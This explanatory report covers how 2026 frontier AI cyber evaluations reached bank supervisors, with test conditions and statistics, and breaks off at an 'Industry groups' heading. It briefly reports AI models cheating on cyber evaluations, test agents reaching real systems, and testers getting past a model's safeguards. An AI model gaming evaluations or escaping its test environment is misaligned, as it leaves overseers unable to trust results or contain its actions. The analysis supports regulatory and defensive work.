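# How sector regulators turn frontier AI capability evaluations into binding expectations

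## What is a capability evaluation, and what makes a regulator's expectation binding?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 governments have run institutes that test what these models can do, especially in areas such as hacking and biology, where their abilities could cause serious harm. The companies that build the models run similar tests. Regulators of banks, hospitals and utilities each oversee one industry and decide what its firms must do to keep their services safe and running. In 2026 the work of testers and regulators overlapped, mostly on cyber attacks, when financial regulators in countries including Australia and Canada told firms to prepare for attackers equipped with frontier models.

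### How testers set up an evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, rather than what it does in ordinary use. The score can change with the testers' choice of task, model version and tools, and with how long and how often they let the model try. It can also change with elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, software and computing power.

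*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), illustrates these choices. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI used two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a planted weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model attempts a multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can also use estimates of human working time to express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

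AISI directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally trigger a security alert.

A model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it run a command, read the result and try again. The same model can do much more with a good scaffold than with a poor one. For this reason, *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, advises financial firms to assess the cyber risk of the whole AI system rather than the model alone.

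A score also depends on the token budget. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word, so a cap on tokens limits the computing power used in one attempt. In a single publication, AISI reported allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. It expected Mythos Preview to do even better with more than 100 million. A score under a cap therefore measures what the model can do with that many tokens, and someone with a larger budget might get more from it.

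The number of attempts also affects how a result should be interpreted. AISI gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each capture-the-flag task and ten at the range. A model with an average success rate of 20% has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The higher figure applies to an attacker who can fail nine times unnoticed, as on a range without defenders. On a watched network, an early failure may end the attack. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. If it succeeds in five of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

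Finally, testers have to say which version of the model they used and whether its safeguards were on. During training, developers save many versions, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and later checkpoints under the same name can score differently. Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards. Testing such a version measures what the model can do, while testing with safeguards on comes closer to measuring what a customer, or a criminal with a customer's account, could get out of it.

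### Who tests, and who regulates

The UK was first to set up a state body for this work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the new institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. It would share its findings with regulators and others where appropriate. The government later renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), the government announced in July 2026 that responsibility for AI policy and for dealings with the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute is now part of that department.

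Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, tests models under agreements with their developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

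Sector regulators cannot see much of this work. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the US centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. A state insurance commissioner or a foreign bank supervisor who wants to know the conditions of a CAISI test may find no public document that describes them.

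Developers publish more. When they release a model, they report their own tests of it in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers topics including chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, cyber skills, and the model's tendency to act against its instructions. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final checkpoint with safeguards on, whereas CAISI often tests with safeguards off. Two scores published under the same model name can therefore measure different things. Anthropic also corrected the card the day after publishing it, so the date of the copy matters when citing it.

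The obvious weakness of a system card is that the company evaluates its own product. In 2023 the UK government complained that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. Independent evaluators partly address this weakness. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations and the private testing firm Andon Labs, and considered their results in its own risk assessment. But the developer still decides which private groups get access.

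None of these bodies generally has any power over a bank, a hospital or a water company. Neither AISI nor Anthropic can order a bank to patch its software, for example. Sector regulators, which each oversee one industry, have that power. In finance, the regulators who examine individual firms are called supervisors. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's statement of what it wants firms to do, usually based on a rule already in force. Most of the 2026 expectations concern operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep critical services running through a disruption or restore them afterwards.

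### The degrees of legal force

Regulators can put a demand in many forms, and the form decides what happens to a firm that ignores it.

A statute or rule has the most force. The central one in EU finance is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that requires financial firms to identify, manage and monitor the risks in their technology. Lawmakers adopted it in December 2022, long before Mythos Preview, and its duties apply whatever tool an attacker uses. The EU also regulates the models themselves through the AI Act, which has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Those rules apply to the companies that supply the models and do not cover how a bank should defend itself against one.

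A licence condition is binding because a firm that breaks it risks losing its permission to do business. There is no documented case of a financial regulator using one to respond to frontier AI. Crisanto and colleagues list the responses of authorities in eleven jurisdictions, and none is a licence condition. The closest is an open letter of 8 May 2026, in which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission called on holders of financial services licences to strengthen their defences but did not amend any licence.

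Supervisors can also make a finding against a single firm, typically after an inspection, and require it to fix the weakness. Findings are hard to ignore because the supervisor knows the firm and comes back to check. Claudia Buch chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In a letter to the chief executives of those banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told them to deal with open findings on technology and security without delay. Those findings came from on-site inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 stress test, not from any evaluation of an AI model.

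The same letter is the clearest example of a demand with a deadline. Buch wanted a plan of action from every bank by 31 October 2026, and said supervisors would discuss it with the bank and monitor its progress. She named no penalty for lateness, and she offered the detailed measures in the annex "for consideration", so the deadline was much firmer than what the plan had to contain. The law firm A&O Shearman still called the letter a "material escalation of supervisory expectations" in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

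Guidance sets out what a regulator thinks firms should do, without creating a new duty and usually without setting a deadline. On 15 May 2026 the FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, noting that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Guidance can also be addressed to supervisors. The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities issued such a statement on 31 July, which ESMA (2026), the securities authority, presented as a call for consistent supervision across the financial sector.

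A formal warning can require less than guidance does, even though it is more solemn. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, adopted its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) on 25 June under powers in its founding regulation, and the text later appeared in the EU's Official Journal. But the warning is "of a general nature". The ESRB asked authorities to reflect its concerns in their own work, within their mandates, and set no deadline for any bank.

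Speeches have no legal force. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called on 14 July for more international coordination on testing frontier models before release, but this created no new duty for firms. Firms still listen to such speeches because they are an easy way to learn what supervisors are likely to ask about next.

### How guidance comes to bind

The disclaimer in the joint statement of May 2026 formally leaves a UK bank free to do nothing in response, but the bank's lawyers would probably advise against that because of how regulators write financial rules. A rule on systems and controls sets a general standard rather than listing every attack a firm must withstand, and whether a firm meets that standard depends on the threats it faces. Once the regulator has announced that the threats are worse, controls that were good enough last year may fall short this year, even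 though the rule's wording has not changed.

Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reads the UK statement this way. It points to the FCA's existing rules on senior management arrangements, systems and controls (SYSC) and its Principles for Businesses, and tells clients to expect the FCA to judge their controls against a more demanding threat environment. If an attacker later got in through a flaw that a regulated firm had been slow to patch, the FCA could bring its case under the existing rules, with the statement as evidence that the firm had notice. Because the statement is guidance, the firm could reply that its other controls were adequate for a business of its size, an argument that a precise rule might not allow.

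The authorities wrote that firms "should consider" automated and AI-enabled defences. Baker McKenzie found it unclear whether they meant all firms or only those that use frontier AI themselves, and recommended that firms decide either way and write down their reasons. Examiners can ask to see those written reasons, which makes the suggestion more like a requirement. Ropes & Gray likewise describe the authorities' statement as a structured basis for assessing how well prepared firms are.

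Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to read such signals strongly. Baker McKenzie cites no case in which the FCA has punished anyone on this basis. The mechanism is ordinary, though, and the ECB relied on it too. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* describes the central bank as using DORA as leverage.

It also explains why the conditions of a test matter to a bank that will never run one. Under a general standard, the regulator's description of the threat largely determines what the law requires, and a new description can change those requirements without a vote in the legislature. If the regulator overstates what a model can do against a defended network, the standard rises further than the evidence supports, and if it understates the danger, firms can comply and still be exposed.

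### April 2026

Most of the relevant documents trace back to one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to participants in a defensive programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, mostly technology companies but including one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. AISI published its own test of the model on 13 April.

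Bank supervisors had rarely faced a case in which a developer judged its own product too dangerous for general release, for reasons that directly concerned the software banks run. Most banks could not try the model and depended largely on the developer's account and on a test by an institute with no authority over them. The restriction eased in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse. By then regulators had begun to act. Australia's prudential regulator had written to its industry on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, with a warning that named Mythos. Buch's letter, which came in July, named no model. She described a long-term shift that did not depend on "any single tool".

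## What did the 2026 cyber evaluations measure and find?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. By August, at least five models had completed it. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported that it completed the simulation in one of ten attempts. Four closed-weight models, which users can access only through a service the developer controls, had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

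The two institutes last updated those figures on 12 August, and neither has published a newer result on how far a model can get through a network. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but by late November it had not announced results from one in any of its blog titles. Every completed run of "The Last Ones" therefore took place on a network that nobody was defending. The newest tests against better-protected targets come from a developer and a private firm that worked with it.

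### Tests on real software

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts a model in this class if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened software has built-in protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit, but it is not necessarily monitored for attacks.

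OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They then supervised for safety and checked results, but could not offer ideas. Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Adapting the attack to that release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

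This is stronger evidence about well-protected software than AISI had in April. The absence of defenders also matters less here, because a real attacker can look for flaws on a private copy of the software, where nobody can interfere. Defenders could interfere when the attacker uses the flaw against an organisation, but OpenAI did not test that stage. It also did not report how many attempts the model made, so the trials show that Astra can do this but not how reliably.

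*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security laboratory Irregular, covers a larger sample of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no prepared route to the goal. Astra solved 86 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, so the predictions were evidently rough. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" tier. For one of Astra's successes, an attack on a browser component, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

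Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, while OpenAI reported success against a "hardened" browser and operating system. Both can be true, because the testers used different targets and Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's trials. Irregular did not publish how much of either it allowed. Neither tester defined its term precisely enough for an outsider to tell how much the targets differ.

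Irregular also ran a set of 22 shorter tasks that included something close to a test of stealth. Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% in evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. The sample is small, and Irregular did not describe the defences involved. But if the pattern holds, models are improving faster at breaking in than at going unnoticed, and scores from undefended ranges will increasingly overstate what they can do on a monitored network.

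### Turning known flaws into working attacks

Much of the developers' own evidence comes from tests with easier starting points. The tester gives the model a flaw that is already public, and the model has to build an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, uses this approach with 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It has 16 milestones for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

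Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and succeeded with that. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

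Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in the same month, has a lower reported score on ExploitBench, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two companies count differently. Anthropic reported an average of 11.80 milestones out of 16 per attempt. OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any of them ended in full code execution, so its score reflects what an attacker could achieve in five attempts rather than in a typical one. Anthropic also ran a version in which the scaffold automatically prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. This raised the average to 12.61, which shows that part of the measured ability depended on that prompt.

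Even the ranking of models depends on the type of task. In June Anthropic compared several models on ExploitBench with safeguards off, using the benchmark's own scaffold. Mythos Preview captured 69% of the milestones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 34%. The same two models scored almost the same on AISI's tests, which cover a wider range of skills. A regulator who wants to know whether a second company has matched Mythos would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which results it used.

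ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed with several partners including Anthropic and OpenAI, is much larger, with 869 flaws in browsers, open-source programs and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must exploit that flaw to run code and retrieve a secret, with no credit for partial progress. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported gains over their earlier models, but their results are not comparable because Anthropic stopped attempts after two or six hours, while OpenAI capped tokens and set no time limit.

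An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge, which is a weakness. The check is still necessary, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI ran a newer version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline. This precaution also makes it harder for a model to reach real systems, as agents running ExploitGym had done earlier in the year.

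In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 built 245 working exploits in 250 attempts against the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. The attempts started from 50 categories of crash that an earlier model had found, so the figure does not mean that Mythos 5.1 found 245 new flaws. Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the test left out the browser's sandbox.

In another test, Anthropic gave the model about 830 entry points into open-source software and no hints about where the flaws were. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials but took full control of the program's execution on only 17 targets, or about 2%. The previous model, Mythos 5, caused at least a crash in 80.0% of trials and took full control on 13 targets. The newer model was no better at finding flaws, but it was better at exploiting them. The success rate on this test can be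 anywhere from about 2% to 79%, depending on how severe an outcome must be to count as a success.

All these Anthropic results are for the model with safeguards off. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has filters that flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers the filters extremely difficult, but not impossible, to defeat.

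### AISI's ranges, April to August

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) April tests of Mythos Preview mattered most to regulators because they were the main independent evidence available when the first warnings went out. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and averaged about 18 steps in the other seven. Its average across all ten was 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

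AISI gave the model access to a network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token cap. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 adds that the range contains an intentional attack path, a complete route through the network that a real network may not have.

The token cap makes the score underestimate what the model could do with more computing power, while the other test conditions make the range easier to attack than a real company's network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

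AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of technology that runs power stations and waterworks. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office IT that an attacker must cross before reaching the controls. The test therefore provided almost no evidence about the model's ability to attack the controls themselves.

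In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. The model's name had not changed, so a regulator who cited "the AISI result for Mythos Preview" in early May would have had an out-of-date figure within weeks.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it succeeded in two of ten attempts in AISI's tests and, like the first Mythos checkpoint, failed "Cooling Tower" in the IT section. This result showed that the jump in April was not limited to one company. GPT-5.5 was also already on general sale, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. AISI took six hours to develop a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious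 cyber request it tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

AISI's published figures for both models later changed. In its May post, AISI credited GPT-5.5 with three completions instead of two. A chart description in The Decoder labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a different version the second time.

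Mythos Preview's expert-task score also changed, from 73% in AISI's April post to 68.6% in the GPT-5.5 comparison. The comparison gave scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four would fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, Mythos Preview's successes fell by about five, from 77 to 72 out of 105 attempts. The reason is unclear. AISI may have rerun the model, rescored some attempts or changed the tasks. The whole suite did change at some point, from 95 tasks in the GPT-5.5 test to 96 by July.

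Chance could easily produce a gap that small between two sets of 105 attempts, so it is not evidence that the model got worse. But the gap can change which model appears to be ahead. Comparing the April figure of 73% with GPT-5.5's 71.4% would put Mythos Preview ahead, while AISI's like-for-like comparison put GPT-5.5 ahead by less than the margin of error.

### What ten attempts can show

The table gives the 95% exact interval for each model's result on "The Last Ones", on the assumption that its ten attempts were independent.

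| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for true success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | CAISI |
| Best closed-weight model by August | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | CAISI |

The interval excludes success rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. If the first Mythos checkpoint had a true rate below 7%, it would complete three or more of ten attempts less than 2.5% of the time. If its true rate were above 65%, it would complete three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

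The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap heavily. If the two versions were equally capable, the probability of a split at least as uneven as three and six successes out of ten would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. These results alone therefore do not show that the later checkpoint was better at this range. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI had other grounds for calling the later checkpoint stronger, including that checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower".

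The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.21 for a more famous comparison, Mythos Preview's three completions against none for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, but completions alone are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 could never have done it. The average number of steps uses more of the data because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

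Ten attempts per model can still reveal larger gaps. Kimi K3 succeeded once and the best closed-weight model seven times. If the two were equally capable, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.02. CAISI and AISI also found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. A supervisor can reasonably rely on these cyber ranges to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank the strong ones.

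### Token budgets and the time horizon

More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the token cap would still lower the scores. AISI reported in a July post that raising such caps changes measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to advance. Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so a low cap understates their ability more than that of older models and makes progress look slower than it is.

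Attackers have little reason to stay within the cap. In July AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. Ten attempts would therefore cost about $850, which is trivial compared with what a successful attack on a company could bring in.

AISI deliberately sets a low cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt for its time-horizon estimate, the figure behind the claim that AI's cyber ability doubles every few months. AISI takes a set of self-contained security tasks, assigns each one the time a human expert would need, and measures how often a model succeeds. It then works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. With this cap, AISI estimated that length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

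AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the slower rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

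The 4.7-month estimate is less precise than it looks. Human experts have timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other durations are expert guesses. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the cap, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Once a model solves every task, the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate a horizon for the latest models.

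Two checks support the general trend. When AISI left out any single model, its pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included, using data from METR, a research non-profit that applies a similar method to software engineering tasks. The evidence for rapid growth on self-contained tasks is therefore good, but it does not show that the ability to break into a defended bank doubles at the same rate, because the suite contains no defenders and AISI leaves its cyber ranges out of the calculation.

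### How soon anyone can download these abilities

For most of 2026, regulators could take some comfort that companies controlled access to the strongest models and could filter requests, ban users or withdraw a model. These controls don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove its safeguards and keep their copies indefinitely. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

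AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. AISI matched each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 self-contained tasks. On the ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Internal AISI tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

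CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6, which supports the lower end of the estimate. The seven-month figure has weaker support because it comes from only a few ranges. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish its weights later that month. The model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. It was far behind the most capable models at building exploits. On ExploitBench, it never achieved full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while those models did so on 20 on average.

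Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of projection. Its estimate describes how quickly open models caught up with closed models released up to February, before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open developers may take longer to repeat those jumps.

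## How does an evaluation reach a sector regulator?

Claudia Buch's July 2026 letter, which asked the euro area's largest banks for plans against AI-enabled attacks, ends with 13 references, none of which is an AISI evaluation or a developer's system card. Buch pointed banks to cyber security agencies in Europe, Canada, Australia and Singapore, to industry groups, and to the UK authorities' joint statement. In the published record, test results therefore reach supervisors mostly through intermediaries, each of which passes on a different part of what the testers found. Developers also brief officials in private.

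### Cyber security agencies

A national cyber security agency advises organisations on defending their networks, so a bank supervisor has good reason to rely on its technical judgement. In the UK, this is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview with GCHQ, AISI is largely responsible for safety testing, and the NCSC works closely with it on cyber-capable models and the robustness of their safeguards.

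The two bodies also wrote a blog post together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes it as a guide to using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate responses. Buch's list includes three NCSC posts, all of them advice to defenders, judging by their titles. This connects the ECB to AISI indirectly, through the NCSC, but a supervisor would still need AISI's own publications to find a token budget or a number of attempts.

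British cyber officials pass on doubts about the tests. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes work by a joint unit of the NCSC and the science department. It cites AISI's evaluations but warns that results from synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

The route from evaluation to regulator is easier to trace through CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions. Buch cited CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* twice, in a footnote and in the annex. The paper includes several of the developers' own results. Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits for Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. CERT-EU gave the number of Firefox attempts only as "several hundred", so readers cannot work out the success rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex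 reported a score of 90% on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of critical flaws in real software. CERT-EU included no scores from AISI and cited it only to support the view that layered defences and early detection are still valuable.

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CERT-EU had also done its own testing. Its staff built a system of AI agents from publicly available models and used it to look for weaknesses in production-grade applications. The agents consistently found real, exploitable flaws, but CERT-EU gave no figures.

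The most senior warning came on 22 June 2026, when the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned that frontier models will transform cyber attack and defence within months, and urged leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with outdated software, tighten access and prepare for incidents. They acknowledged that these actions were not new. The statement contains the least evidence of any of the warnings, and names no model, developer or evaluation.

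Leaving out the names keeps the advice from going out of date when a new checkpoint scores differently. The agencies may also have had secret evidence. But a regulator who relies on the statement cannot tell which tests support the estimate of "months", or whether those tests included defenders.

### Researchers at central banks and other financial bodies

One AISI result did reach Buch's letter indirectly. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reprints AISI's chart of how many steps models completed in the simulation "The Last Ones" as they used more tokens. It also reports that models released at the end of 2025 completed only 34% of the simulation on average. The ESRB drew on this note for the formal warning that Buch cited, though the warning does not name any evaluation.

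The warning in turn cites Buch's request to the banks as an example of what authorities were doing. The ECB and the ESRB published the two documents on the same day, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, passes on more of the detail. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 directly. Notes under its charts give the token caps for both kinds of test and the number of attempts at the range. Crisanto and colleagues, also at the BIS, cited five AISI posts, kept the caveat that the ranges lack defenders, and noted that they also have fewer systems and users than a real company's network.

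These papers came out in July and September, after Australian and UK authorities had already written to firms. They give their authors' views, and no supervisor has to follow them. But Crisanto and colleagues thanked the authorities they covered for comments, which suggests some supervisors saw this material before publication.

Research papers can also make a test condition look like a finding. AISI capped token use on its range at 100 million, a limit that does not show how many tokens a real attack would need. Aldasoro and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a full attack consumes about 100 million tokens and would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, or about a fifth as much with models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

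The prices are also hard to reconcile with AISI's figure of about $85 for an attempt of that length with Opus 4.6. A fifth of the BIS estimate is $1,000 to $2,000, roughly 12 to 24 times as much, possibly because most of the tokens in a long attempt are text the model has already read, for which developers charge much less. Crisanto and colleagues repeated the estimate for Mythos Preview in September, so supervisors may now know that estimate better than AISI's.

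### Briefings from the developer

In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks together at short notice to discuss the model, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. AISI published its test the following Monday, 13 April. The officials therefore acted before any independent evaluation was public, relying on Anthropic's account and whatever the government knew privately.

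The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, moved more slowly. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in April the FSB was collecting information about Mythos from its members to share among regulators. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, then asked Anthropic for a briefing. On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman of Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would discuss the model's capabilities with finance ministries and central banks. Two days later, *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement* (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026) reported that the FSB wanted to hear from AI developers generally.

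These reports describe a planned briefing, and the FSB's later public statements do not confirm that it took place. After a meeting on 1 June, the FSB (2026) reported members' concern that frontier models could sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed patching could add to the problems. On 31 August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, calling for safe model releases and strong recovery plans. The FSB's summary of that letter does not cite an evaluation either.

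In a private briefing, a developer can tell officials things that it cannot publish. Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and publishing their details would have helped attackers. Officials can also ask how a test worked. But the developer chooses what to present, and if a bank's supervisor later relies on what the developer told officials, the bank has no record to check.

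The developer also has a commercial interest in how the briefing goes. Crisanto and colleagues note accusations that Anthropic was amplifying fear to draw attention to its products. According to a count they cite, Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 30 times. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic may publish more about safety, and AISI found in its test that the model was a clear advance. A regulator still has reason to want a second source.

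### Industry groups

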